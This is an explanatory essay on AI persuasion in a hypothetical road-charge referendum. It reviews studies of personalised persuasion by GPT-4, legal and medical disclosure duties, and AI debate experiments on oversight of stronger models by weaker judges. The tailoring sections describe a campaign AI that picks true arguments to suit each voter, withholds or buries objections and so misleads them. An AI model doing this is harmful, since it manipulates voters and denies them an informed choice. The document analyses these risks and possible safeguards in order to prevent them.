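*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether personal data make a persuader more effective. In the study, 900 Americans debated either another participant or GPT-4 in writing for ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the debate proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

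The researchers compared each group with people who had debated a human without personal data:

| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement with the opponent | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only GPT-4 with personal data clearly beat the human opponents. Salvi and colleagues also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the data than without, but they withdrew this claim in an *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that the data raised the odds by 48.7 per cent, with a plausible range from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent. The data may have helped GPT-4 a lot, but the experiment was too small to show that they helped at all. The experiment is also only weak evidence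 that humans can't use such data, because the human debaters had to read the profile and write their arguments within the same few minutes.

Larger experiments have found little or no gain from tailoring. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write short messages on four political issues for an experiment with 8,587 people. Messages tailored to the reader's demographic and political attributes moved opinions by 4.83 points. The best generic message moved them by 6.20, though the difference could be due to chance. Messages tailored to the wrong attributes moved them by 3.12. Tailoring to nine attributes instead of one made no detectable difference.

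*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on school teaching with 1,819. Most of the AI's approaches moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points, and tailored messages did no better than generic ones. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about 2 points, but not a gain as small as the 0.4 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found across 19 models.

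The evidence on framing an argument in the listener's moral terms is more favourable. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which arguments framed around people's own moral values changed attitudes more than generic ones. It also cites 57 studies of printed health materials in which personalised versions changed behaviour more. However, Hackenburg and colleagues found that moral appeals did worse than a basic instruction to be persuasive. People who carefully design a moral appeal for an audience they know may do better than an AI that has to guess a stranger's values.

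Research from 2026 hasn't settled whether personalised arguments persuade better than generic ones. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in the second of two studies but not in the first. Falsely personalised appeals did worse than both kinds. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports the result stated in its title, but notes that researchers have studied personalised counterspeech comparatively little.

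### Why the findings differ

Some of the disagreement is about what the persuader needs to know about the listener. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that Hackenburg and Margetts had used simple demographics when rich psychological profiles might work better. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky provided some support for this in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), where they found that political advertisements matched to people's personalities had an advantage. Hackenburg and Margetts answered in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that age, race and party strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns actually have this information. They added that several of the studies cited against them had not directly measured attitude change in a randomised experiment.

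The choice of measure can change the result. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) distinguishes how persuasive people think an AI is from how much their attitudes change. It describes experiments on charitable giving in which the AI's emotional language and apparent personality affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

A persuader can also guess wrong about the listener. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes, for example by treating all Democrats as holding the most common Democratic view. In their experiment, a message tailored to the wrong attributes was about 3 points less effective than the generic one. If a correct guess had gained 2 points, the AI would have had to guess right for three people in five for its tailored messages to do as well on average as the generic one.

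The experiments also differed in what they tailored. Argyle and colleagues had an AI summarise the main argument of each message. The summaries of the tailored and generic versions overlapped heavily, which showed that tailoring had changed the presentation but not the core argument. This was intentional, because it let the researchers compare methods of delivery fairly, but they therefore didn't test choosing a different argument for each person. Salvi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 did choose different arguments. Its writing style was about the same with and without participants' personal data, so they suggest that any advantage came from which issues it raised.

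Profiles may add so little in conversation for the simpler reason that an AI with no data about the resident learns about her from her first reply and can adapt to her from then on. So experiments that give one chatbot a profile and withhold it from another compare two AIs that both tailor their arguments. A small difference between them shows only that the AI needs very little information in advance, and tailoring may still be effective.

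### How sound arguments can still mislead

The objection to tailoring doesn't depend on tailoring having a large effect. In *A Too Intimate Internet*, Mitchell (2024) describes Peter, a candidate who resolves to campaign only with well-reasoned, evidence-based arguments. He gathers data on the voters and shows each of them only the arguments most likely to convince that person. He shows nothing to people he can't win over, since they might start preparing objections.

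Mitchell's criticism draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people rely on one another to be as informative as the purpose of their conversation requires. Suppose a driver asks the way to the station, and a passer-by truthfully says it is at the end of the next road but doesn't mention that the road is one-way. The driver assumes the passer-by would have mentioned any obstacle, and is misled. Peter's voters similarly assume that he would have mentioned any policy he cared about. Each voter sees part of what Peter stands for and takes it for more or less the whole, and so is misled about what kind of candidate he is.

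Leaving out an argument for something can hide a reason against it, because one voter's reason to support a candidate can be another's reason to oppose him. Peter leaves out exactly those policies that a given voter would dislike. The same can happen with the road charge. If the money will pay for cheaper parking for visitors from other towns, that may win over a shopkeeper and annoy the resident. An AI that mentions the parking only to shopkeepers withholds evidence that the resident would count against the charge, although the campaign regards it as a point in favour.

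Peter could reply that he leaves things out to be brief. Mitchell answers that Peter's campaign isn't brief, because it shows each voter the same few arguments over and over. A better defence is that everybody expects campaigners to be selective. But a voter who expects a biased case may still assume that her neighbours are hearing the same one, and she can allow for a campaign's enthusiasm more easily than for arguments selected to suit her.

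### Ten considerations and five groups of voters

Suppose there are five considerations for the charge and five against it. The five in favour are all true, and each convinces a different fifth of the voters while leaving the rest unmoved. Suppose also that three in five voters would give at least one of the considerations against the charge more weight than the one that convinces them.

| What each voter hears | Considerations seen | Support for the charge |
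|---|---|---|
| The same consideration in favour | 1 in 10 | 20% |
| The consideration in favour that convinces her | 1 in 10 | 100% |
| Three in favour, picked at random | 3 in 10 | 60% |
| All ten | 10 in 10 | 40% |

Tailoring lets a proposal that would lose after a full hearing win unanimously, without any false statements. The voters also agree on less than the vote suggests, because no single reason has convinced more than a fifth of them.

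Real voters are less neat than this, and no AI could pick the right consideration every time. But the campaign needs only a majority, so it would win by picking correctly for just over half of the voters. In the third row, an AI with no personal data can win 60 per cent of voters by trying three considerations on everybody. This may be why profiles seem to matter so little to an AI that talks at length.

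The example assumes that voters take what they hear at face value. *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova, 2025) shows that a similar result is possible even when voters reason perfectly and the campaign can't lie. The model can be illustrated with a town that already has a road charge and is voting on a new one. The new charge could be anything from £1 lower than the current one to £1 higher, with every amount equally likely, and only the campaign knows the amount. The campaign needs votes from both drivers, who want the charge to be 20p lower, and people who live in the centre, who want it to be 40p higher.

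If everyone gets the same information, the campaign can never win, because anything that attracts one group to the new charge puts off the other. With private messages, it can tell drivers that the change will be between 40p down and 20p up, and people in the centre that it will be between 40p down and 80p up. The campaign sends each message only when that message is true. Each range is just good enough, on average, to win over the group that hears it. Both messages are true whenever the change is between 40p down and 20p up, so the campaign wins 30 per cent of the time. When it wins, one group has nearly always voted for a change it would have rejected if it had known the amount. The campaign's chances rise to about 34 per cent if people in the centre want an increase of 50p, because they are then less satisfied with the existing charge and easier to persuade.

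### Publishing, disclosing and adding the other side

Titova recommends publicising all campaign advertisements. That would work in the example, because people in the centre would see that the campaign had promised drivers a rise of no more than 20p, and would vote against the new charge. Publication is best at exposing this kind of inconsistency. It helps less in the example with ten considerations, where a voter who reads all five published arguments for the charge will still be convinced, because the campaign has no reason to publish the other five.

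Publishing is also harder for conversations than for advertisements, which have only a few versions. Every chat is different, and the resident may have talked about her health or her sister's job. Instead of the chats, the campaign could publish the AI's instructions and every consideration it uses, along with how often it raises each one with drivers, shopkeepers and other large groups. Few residents would read this, but journalists and the No campaign would, and they could tell everyone else what the campaign was telling only some people.

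Telling the resident what the AI knew about her would give her information she probably couldn't work out herself. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, people who read a tailored message were only about 4 percentage points more likely than those who read the generic one to say that their message would appeal most to someone somewhat similar to themselves. But a list of facts, such as her age and that she drives to work, wouldn't tell her how the AI used them. It would be more useful to tell her that the AI chose this argument from five because she had mentioned a night shift. The notice should also cover anything the AI inferred during the chat, including from any sensors, since *Sensed but Not Told* examines an AI that adapts to people's physiological signals without telling them.

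Disclosure could backfire, however. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes a definition of tailoring that includes merely signaling that a message is meant for the recipient, so that she pays more attention. A notice that the AI chose an argument especially for her might also make her more attentive to it. A town should test the wording before requiring such a notice.

The most direct remedy is to require the AI to give each listener the consideration against the charge that would weigh most with them, too. In the example with ten considerations, each voter would then hear two of them, and support would fall from 100 per cent to 40, the same as after a full hearing. The two figures match exactly only because each decision in the example depends on two considerations. In a real vote, several smaller objections might together outweigh the argument in favour, and a voter who heard only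 the strongest objection would miss the others.

The rule would also have to define "strongest". If it meant the argument most likely to change the resident's mind, the AI would choose, for both sides, whatever she found hardest to resist. A better definition would be the true consideration that would matter most to her if she understood it fully. That might be the fact that the last bus leaves before her sister's shift ends.

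The campaign's AI would have a strong incentive to choose a weaker objection, or to obscure a good one with a long reply. Auditors could invent a set of voters, give the same descriptions to the campaign's AI and to the No campaign, and compare the objections each chose. Using invented voters would avoid sharing the resident's details with a second campaign. If the AI repeatedly missed objections that the No campaign found immediately, the town would have good evidence that the AI was breaking the rule.

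## Borrowing rules from courts, medicine and other professions

Courts, hospitals and financial firms all have rules for conversations between skilled people and those who can't match them. In American courts, lawyers must volunteer facts that hurt their own case whenever a judge hears only one side. A town could borrow such a rule for its road-charging AI, provided that the conditions that make the rule work for people also hold for an AI.

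### When a judge hears only one side

US states adopt the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct with their own changes. Rule 3.3 covers honesty towards a court. The Nebraska Judicial Branch's version, *Candor toward the tribunal*, bars lawyers from knowingly making false statements or offering false evidence. It also requires them to tell the judge about any binding legal authority that directly contradicts their client's position, if the other side hasn't mentioned it.

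In an ordinary hearing, a lawyer can stay silent about facts that hurt her client, because the other side has its own lawyer to present them. Only one side appears at an ex parte hearing, for instance when someone seeks an urgent order to stop a demolition before the owner can get to court. The lawyer must then tell the judge all the material facts she knows that would help the judge make an informed decision, including the unfavourable ones. The reason, according to the official comment, is that such a hearing has "no balance of presentation by opposing advocates". *Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings*, a chapter on legal ethics, adds that the judge depends wholly on that lawyer for the facts.

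This is the closest legal match to the resident's chat, where nobody is present to argue the other side. In a private chat, the AI would have to supply the No campaign's facts itself, though it could reasonably leave them to the campaign if the two were debating in public.

The rule also casts doubt on the idea that a campaign may be selective as long as voters know who is talking. The lawyer has to disclose the unfavourable facts even though the judge knows whom the lawyer represents. A listener who knows that a speaker is partial can suspect that facts are missing, but doesn't know which ones.

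Applying the rule to an AI means deciding what the AI "knows". A lawyer knows what is in her file, but a model may have absorbed thousands of relevant facts in training. The town could use the same test as for candour and count the AI as knowing whatever it readily tells somebody else. The limit to "material" facts also matters, because an AI that added thirty minor caveats to every conversation would leave the resident with even more to check. The comment limits the duty to facts that the lawyer reasonably believes are necessary for an informed decision.

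Ex parte hearings have two further protections that the chat lacks. First, the judge is responsible for considering the absent party's interests and is trained to do so. Second, the result is usually temporary. In US federal courts, a restraining order made without notice to the other side normally lasts no more than 14 days, and the other side can ask the court to lift it sooner. The resident can't change her vote after polling day, so she would need to hear the No campaign's reply before then. An AI that contacted her the night before would leave her no time to hear it.

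According to the American Bar Association's *Comment on Rule 3.5*, lawyers may not speak privately with judges or jurors during a proceeding unless the law or a court order allows it. A town couldn't sensibly apply that ban to voters, because canvassers routinely talk to them in private, but it could apply the duty of disclosure to those conversations.

Rule 3.3 also requires a lawyer who learns that she has offered false evidence to try to correct it, if necessary by telling the court. This duty lasts until the case is over. An AI could do this better than a human canvasser, who may not remember what he said on each doorstep. If a claim about traffic turned out to be wrong, the campaign could send a correction to everyone who had heard it. But the campaign would have to keep records of people's political conversations, which many residents might object to.

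### Talking to someone who has no lawyer

Rule 4.3, as set out in the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Dealing with Unrepresented Person* (1985), covers lawyers who deal with people who have no lawyer. A lawyer acting for a client may not state or imply that she is disinterested. If the other person misunderstands her role, she must make reasonable efforts to correct the misunderstanding. If that person's interests might conflict with her client's, the only legal advice she may give is to get a lawyer.

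The comments explain that people with little experience of the law may take a lawyer for a neutral authority. The D.C. Bar version says lawyers must take great care not to exploit this assumption. Humiston (2022), writing for lawyers in Minnesota, adds that the rule implicitly guards against overreaching.

The rule still lets the lawyer argue for her client. Once she has explained whom she represents, she may negotiate, offer terms and give her own view of what a document means, but she may not advise the person she is negotiating with.

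A chatbot can easily cross that line, because people are used to asking chatbots for advice. Suppose the resident asks the Yes campaign's AI whether she would be better off under the charge. An AI that followed Rule 4.3 could tell her what the charge would cost and why the campaign thinks it is worthwhile, but it would send her elsewhere for advice on how to vote.

The first two duties are easy for an AI to follow, because it can state its role at the start and repeat it whenever she seems to have forgotten. The third depends on independent advice being available. A person in a legal dispute can at least look for a lawyer, but no profession exists to advise voters, so the town would have to provide an impartial source. Even licensed lawyers don't always comply. Humiston wrote her article after an increase in complaints about lawyers who had neglected their duties to unrepresented people.

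### Equality of arms

These duties limit what a skilled advocate may do. Courts applying European human rights law also consider whether the weaker side has enough help. Under the principle of equality of arms, each side must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case without being at a substantial disadvantage to its opponent.

In *Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights applied this to an extreme mismatch. McDonald's had sued Helen Steel, a part-time bar worker, and David Morris, an unemployed single father, over a leaflet that accused the company of harming people's health and destroying rainforests. English law offered no legal aid for libel cases, so they defended themselves in a trial that lasted 313 court days, with 130 witnesses and about 40,000 pages of documents. McDonald's had specialist barristers throughout and reportedly spent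 more than £10 million on legal costs, while Steel and Morris raised about £40,000 in donations.

They were capable advocates and proved that some of the leaflet's claims were true. According to the European Court of Human Rights, volunteer lawyers also appeared for them at a few hearings, the trial judge rephrased their questions to witnesses, and the Court of Appeal did research to supplement their arguments. The British government argued that this was enough.

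The court disagreed, holding that occasional volunteers and a helpful judge were no substitute for sustained representation by an experienced lawyer who knew the case, and that Britain had denied the pair a fair trial.

The judgment doesn't require total equality. Whether someone needs a lawyer depends on what is at stake, how complex the case is and how well she can represent herself. The court contrasted Steel and Morris with a journalist called McVicar, in whose case it had found no breach. His libel trial lasted just over two weeks and concerned one main allegation, and he was experienced and had a specialist solicitor before the trial.

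Equality of arms protects the people who present a case, not the person who decides it. The resident does both, because she will vote and nobody else in the chat is arguing against the charge. Her personal stake is modest, but the AI may make dozens of claims and she has no training in transport. The AI might help her word her objections, as the judge helped Steel and Morris. The judgment gives her reason to doubt that this would make up for the lack of an advocate, especially since the AI is working for the other side.

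The court addressed the mismatch by strengthening the weaker side rather than limiting McDonald's lawyers. For the resident, that would mean an equally capable advocate against the charge, perhaps another AI. The town would have a duty to provide one, as the state had a duty to Steel and Morris, but governments don't always accept the expense. Statewatch's *UK* reports that after the judgment a British minister told the House of Lords that the government did not intend to extend legal aid generally to libel cases.

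Courts also place equal limits on both sides. The US Supreme Court normally allows each side half an hour of oral argument and 13,000 words for its main brief. Such limits make it harder for a richer party to win by saying more, but they depend on having two sides and a judge with time to study what both wrote. A word limit on the road-charging AI would give the resident less to check, but every word would still come from the Yes campaign.

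Access to the record matters too. McDonald's at first gave Steel and Morris free copies of the daily transcripts, but stopped when the two refused to promise not to publicise what witnesses had said. After that they had to buy the transcripts, and got them about three weeks late. The resident should at least be able to keep a copy of her chat, so she can show it to someone who knows more about transport.

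### Keeping experts and advocates apart

A judge who hears a scientist testify faces the same difficulty as the resident, since he often can't assess the science himself. Courts deal with this partly by giving expert witnesses different duties from advocates.

Under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules in England, an expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to the people who pay her. Her report must state the substance of the instructions she received. Where experts disagree, she must summarise the range of opinion and give reasons for her own view. These rules are meant to stop a paid expert from acting as an advocate.

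The duty to disclose instructions suits an AI particularly well, because a campaign could publish the AI's instructions word for word. The AI could also summarise the range of traffic forecasts for after a charge is introduced. The overriding duty of impartiality fits poorly, because the campaign set the AI up to win votes.

A lawyer generally can't act as advocate and witness in the same trial. But the road-charging AI does both when it argues for the charge and assures the resident that a traffic forecast is reliable. The campaign could separate the two roles by having the AI quote forecasts from an independent body and refer her to that body for any judgement of their reliability.

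Courts also filter expert evidence before a jury hears it. Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that the expert applied reliably. For a campaign's AI, the nearest equivalent would be independent reviewers who approved its factual claims in advance. The public would need to trust them, because they could favour one side by approving its claims too easily.

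Sometimes filtering the evidence isn't enough, and a judge decides the case without a jury. The trial judge in the McDonald's case ruled that he should do this because the case would involve a long examination of documents and complicated scientific evidence. A town that holds a referendum has given the decision to people without expert training, and it can't take the decision back just because the forecasts turn out to be difficult.

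### How much a better lawyer changes the result

If legal safeguards fully made up for differences between advocates, it wouldn't matter much which qualified lawyer a defendant had. Lawyers' results are hard to compare because clients choose lawyers and lawyers choose cases. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) avoids this problem by studying 3,157 murder defendants charged in Philadelphia between 1994 and 2005. The courts there assigned every fifth murder defendant who couldn't afford a lawyer to the public defenders' office, and a judge appointed private lawyers for the others.

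Many defendants changed lawyers. Of those first assigned to the public defenders, 59 per cent had a public defender at their formal arraignment, an early court hearing, compared with 15.5 per cent of the others. Those who switched may have had different kinds of cases, so comparing defendants by their eventual lawyer could mislead. Anderson and Heaton therefore compared them by original assignment and scaled up the difference to account for the switching.

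For example, 26.2 per cent of defendants first assigned a private lawyer received life sentences, compared with 19.5 per cent of those first assigned a public defender. The assignment changed who represented a defendant in about 44 cases out of 100. The effect of actually having a public defender was therefore about 6.7 ÷ 0.44, or 15 percentage points. Adjusting for the defendants' backgrounds and charges raised the estimate slightly:

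| Outcome | Defendants first assigned a private lawyer | Estimated effect of having a public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | −3.7 points (may be chance) |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | −11.0 points |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | −16.1 points |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | −2.6 years |

Public defenders reduced the chance of a life sentence by about 62 per cent and expected time in prison by 24 per cent. The 19 per cent fall in murder convictions is less certain. It would not remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested, and without the adjustments the fall was only 5 percentage points and could have been chance.

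These results don't measure eloquence. The public defenders were salaried, worked in pairs and had investigators. The private lawyers got a flat $2,000 for preparing a case that went to trial, however long they spent on it. Judges and lawyers told Anderson and Heaton that the private lawyers were less likely to prepare thoroughly. Clients of public defenders were also 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty, and many may have avoided a murder conviction by admitting a lesser charge.

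Experience also seems to matter within a single office. Anderson and Heaton cite a study by Abrams and Yoon of randomly assigned public defenders in Nevada, in which each additional year of experience was associated with a 1.7 per cent shorter sentence. In federal courts, Iyengar found that public defenders reduced expected sentences by 16 per cent compared with appointed private lawyers.

All these defendants had qualified lawyers and were tried under the rules of evidence, yet the outcome still depended heavily on which lawyer they got. A town that copied court rules should so expect differences between persuaders to keep affecting the result. Preparation may matter as much as skill at speaking, which fits the experiments in which the AI's lead depended on how much information it supplied and how quickly. We can't tell from the Philadelphia data whether better lawyers made the verdicts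 more accurate.

### What doctors have to tell their patients

A doctor's consultation resembles the resident's chat more than a trial does, because it is private and the listener decides. The UK Supreme Court case *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) concerned Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes whose son suffered severe injuries at birth. Her doctor hadn't mentioned a 9 to 10 per cent risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck. The doctor thought the risk of serious harm to the baby was very small, and that most women who heard about the problem would ask for a caesarean.

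The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The court allowed a narrow exception where disclosure would seriously harm the patient's health, but doctors can't use it to prevent a choice they think unwise.

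This test could help define the strongest objection that the AI should give each listener. The second half requires more of the AI as it learns more about the listener. Once she has mentioned her sister's night shift, the AI should know that the time of the last bus would matter to her. The court also said that doctors don't meet their duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" that she can't reasonably grasp, so an AI couldn't meet the same duty by burying the bus timetable in a long list of risks.

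Doctors may still recommend a treatment. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, allowed this in its 2008 guidance as long as they didn't pressure the patient to accept. An AI could likewise say it favours the charge, provided it explained the drawbacks and accepted a refusal.

The medical rule assumes, however, that the doctor is trying to do the patient good. It also leaves doctors some control over which options they present. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court held that doctors may use their professional judgement to decide which alternatives are reasonable, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgement. A campaign shouldn't have that power, because its AI could present the charge and permanent traffic jams as the only options and never mention bus lanes.

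Patients can also use decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that set out the options in a balanced way and help people work out what matters to them. Stacey and colleagues reviewed 209 trials with 107,698 participants for the research organisation Cochrane in 2024. Compared with usual care, decision aids raised knowledge scores by about 12 points out of 100. Users were also about 75 per cent more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, and less likely to leave the decision to the doctor.

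A town could give residents a similar guide before they talk to any campaign's AI. The trials give good reason to think the guide would leave residents better informed. But the trials don't show whether being better informed would protect people against a highly skilled advocate, because patients in usual care rarely face one. The town should therefore test the guide together with the AI chat.

### Using personal details for the client's benefit

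Financial advisers have a duty that bears on tailoring. Under the rules of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a firm that recommends an investment to a particular client must take reasonable steps to make sure the investment suits her. The firm must ask about her knowledge, finances and objectives, and must not make the recommendation if it can't get the information it needs.

An adviser therefore collects personal details to find out what is good for the client, whereas a campaign's AI collects them to find out what will persuade her. The duty is meant for advisers who work for the client, so it doesn't fit an AI that openly represents the Yes campaign, but it fits a general-purpose assistant much better. If the resident asks her usual assistant how the charge would affect her, it should ask when and how she travels and then give an answer that serves her. It would breach this duty if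 it used those details to steer her towards the vote that a paying third party wanted.

### What the professions have that an AI lacks

Professional rules work partly because of the people and institutions around them. An AI has no exact equivalent of these:

| What the rules rely on | What it does for people | Nearest equivalent for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Lets a regulator stop a dishonest professional from practising | Approval of one model with one set of instructions |
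| Personal liability | Gives the professional something to lose | Liability for the campaign or the developer |
| Opponent of similar skill | Exposes omissions and mistakes | An AI that argues the other side |
| Trained judge | Asks for what is missing and discounts advocacy | Independent auditors, but nobody inside the chat |

An AI would be easier to license than a person in one way, because thousands of copies can run with the same instructions and a regulator can learn something about all of them from one thorough test. But a small change to the model or its instructions could make the result out of date, so the approval would have to lapse with every change. Liability is a weak deterrent if a political campaign closes down after a vote, unless the AI's developer is liable too or the campaign has to pay a deposit in advance.

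Lawmakers have begun to extend some professional rules to AI. In August 2025, a committee of the US courts invited comments on a draft Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which would apply the tests for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. The same month, Illinois barred AI systems from providing therapy on their own. A California law passed that October prohibits AI systems from implying that their health advice comes from a licensed professional.

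A bill introduced in New York in 2025 would make a chatbot's owner liable for harm caused by advice that only a licensed professional may give. The owner couldn't escape liability just by telling users they were talking to a machine. This is sensible, because labels did little to make AI messages less persuasive in the experiments on persuasion.

None of these four measures would cover the road-charging AI. Lawyers accept a duty of candour as a condition of practising in court, but a campaign doesn't need a licence to talk to voters. Courts in the United States and Europe also strongly protect political speech, so they might strike down a law that forced every campaign's AI to present unfavourable facts. The town would take less legal risk if it instead offered an incentive, such as a link from the official referendum website to any AI that accepted the duty and passed regular audits.

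## Adding a second AI that argues the other side

Courts counter a skilled advocate with another of similar skill, and a town could try the same by having a second AI argue against the first. Researchers call this AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a less expert judge. They usually compare it with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. The resident's chat is a consultancy with her as the judge.

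Researchers proposed AI debate to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to answer themselves, not to inform voters. But in both cases a person has to decide between arguments she couldn't have produced.

### How an opponent could help a weaker judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the game in five steps:

1. Both AIs see a question.
2. Each gives an answer, which may be the same.
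3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information.
5. One AI's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to win.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. One AI says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first AI replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller only has to understand the passport problem once an AI has raised it, rather than think of it herself.

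The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle. The idea is that lying is harder because a liar has to make every statement hold up, and the opponent needs to find only one that doesn't. Irving and colleagues therefore want judges to decide against a side once its opponent exposes one flaw, even if its other arguments go unanswered. An AI opposing the road charge then wouldn't have to rebut all 37 of the other side's claims. This rule suits an argument in which each step depends on the last, but it is less suitable if the charge has five separate benefits, because refuting one leaves the other four.

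Irving and colleagues support their hope with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computing they take. The class NP contains problems whose solutions are easy to check, however hard they are to find, such as a very large sudoku. A judge who hears from one AI can settle these by checking the solution it finds. If two AIs argue perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger. It contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe.

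For example, suppose an AI claims that there are 80,000 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them during a debate. But when the opponent disputes the total, the first AI has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. At least one of those figures must be wrong, and the opponent picks a half where the figure is wrong. The two then split that half in the same way. After about twenty halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

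A case for road charging is harder to divide into parts than a range of numbers, and its judge is a voter rather than a computer program. Irving and colleagues' own experiment used a simple image classifier as the judge, which identified handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two competing AIs chose the pixels.

### Early experiments with stories

The first large tests with people were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave judges a question about a long story, a written argument for each of two answers, and limited time to look through the story. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), professional writers added a reply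 to each argument. Judges who saw only the story and extracts from it were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for those who also saw the arguments and replies. The difference could be due to chance.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, made the judges much more dependent on the debaters by not letting them read the story at all. The debaters could show them short quotations verified by software. Most of the debaters were members of New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies, although the consultancies were longer.

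The reason for the difference, which is relevant to the resident, is that an opponent who has read the story can quote key evidence that a dishonest consultant holds back. In 52 per cent of the consultancies that ended in a wrong answer, the judge had failed to get such evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

When GPT-4 replaced the humans, debate lost its advantage over consultancy, with 78 per cent accuracy compared with 80 per cent. GPT-4 was poor at finding evidence and at defending false answers.

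In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters on similar questions. People were right 60 per cent of the time without help, 78 per cent after a consultancy and 88 per cent after a debate. People did no better when they could ask the debaters questions.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AIs were. They had a model write several versions of each argument and used the one that another model judged most persuasive. An AI judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when the consultants were. This is the best evidence that persuasive skill, which endangers a listener in a one-sided conversation, could help her if the persuader had an equally skilled opponent.

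But Khan and colleagues warn that their results depend on verified quotations. Without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out. The resident has no such story to settle the question, though traffic counts and council accounts could settle some claims.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine kinds of task, including mathematics, logic and science, with weaker AIs as judges. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all nine. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters had read an article the judge hadn't seen, but on most other tasks it helped a little or not at all. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but the improvement was smaller than in Khan and colleagues' experiments.

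Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak comparison because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. That criticism is fair if the alternative is an honest assistant. But a campaign chooses its AI's side in advance, so consultancy is the right comparison for the resident.

### Debates about things people already believe

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 because people are more likely to have strong views about them than about the plot of a story they haven't read. Experts had checked the claims against scientific papers. Half of the 68 judges had mainstream views about the disease and half had sceptical ones. GPT-4o argued one side or both, citing sources, and the judges gave an answer before and after seeing the arguments.

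Debate raised accuracy from 63 to 70 per cent. Consultancy left accuracy about the same overall, but among people with mainstream views accuracy fell from 63 to 56 per cent. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge abandoned it about half the time.

Debate did better than consultancy mainly because fewer judges abandoned correct answers. Among judges who started with the right answer, 12 to 20 per cent abandoned it after a debate, compared with 27 to 41 per cent after a consultancy, depending on how confident they had been. Debate was not reliably better at correcting wrong answers, and it corrected only a third of those that judges held most confidently.

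*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments with people, which had 507 participants. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, argued about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Debate raised accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent, but consultancy made no significant difference.

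| Experiment | Without arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, human writers | 75% | not tested | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 50% (guessing) | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 50% (guessing) | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, before → after | see right | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
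| Carro and colleagues, before → after | see right | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

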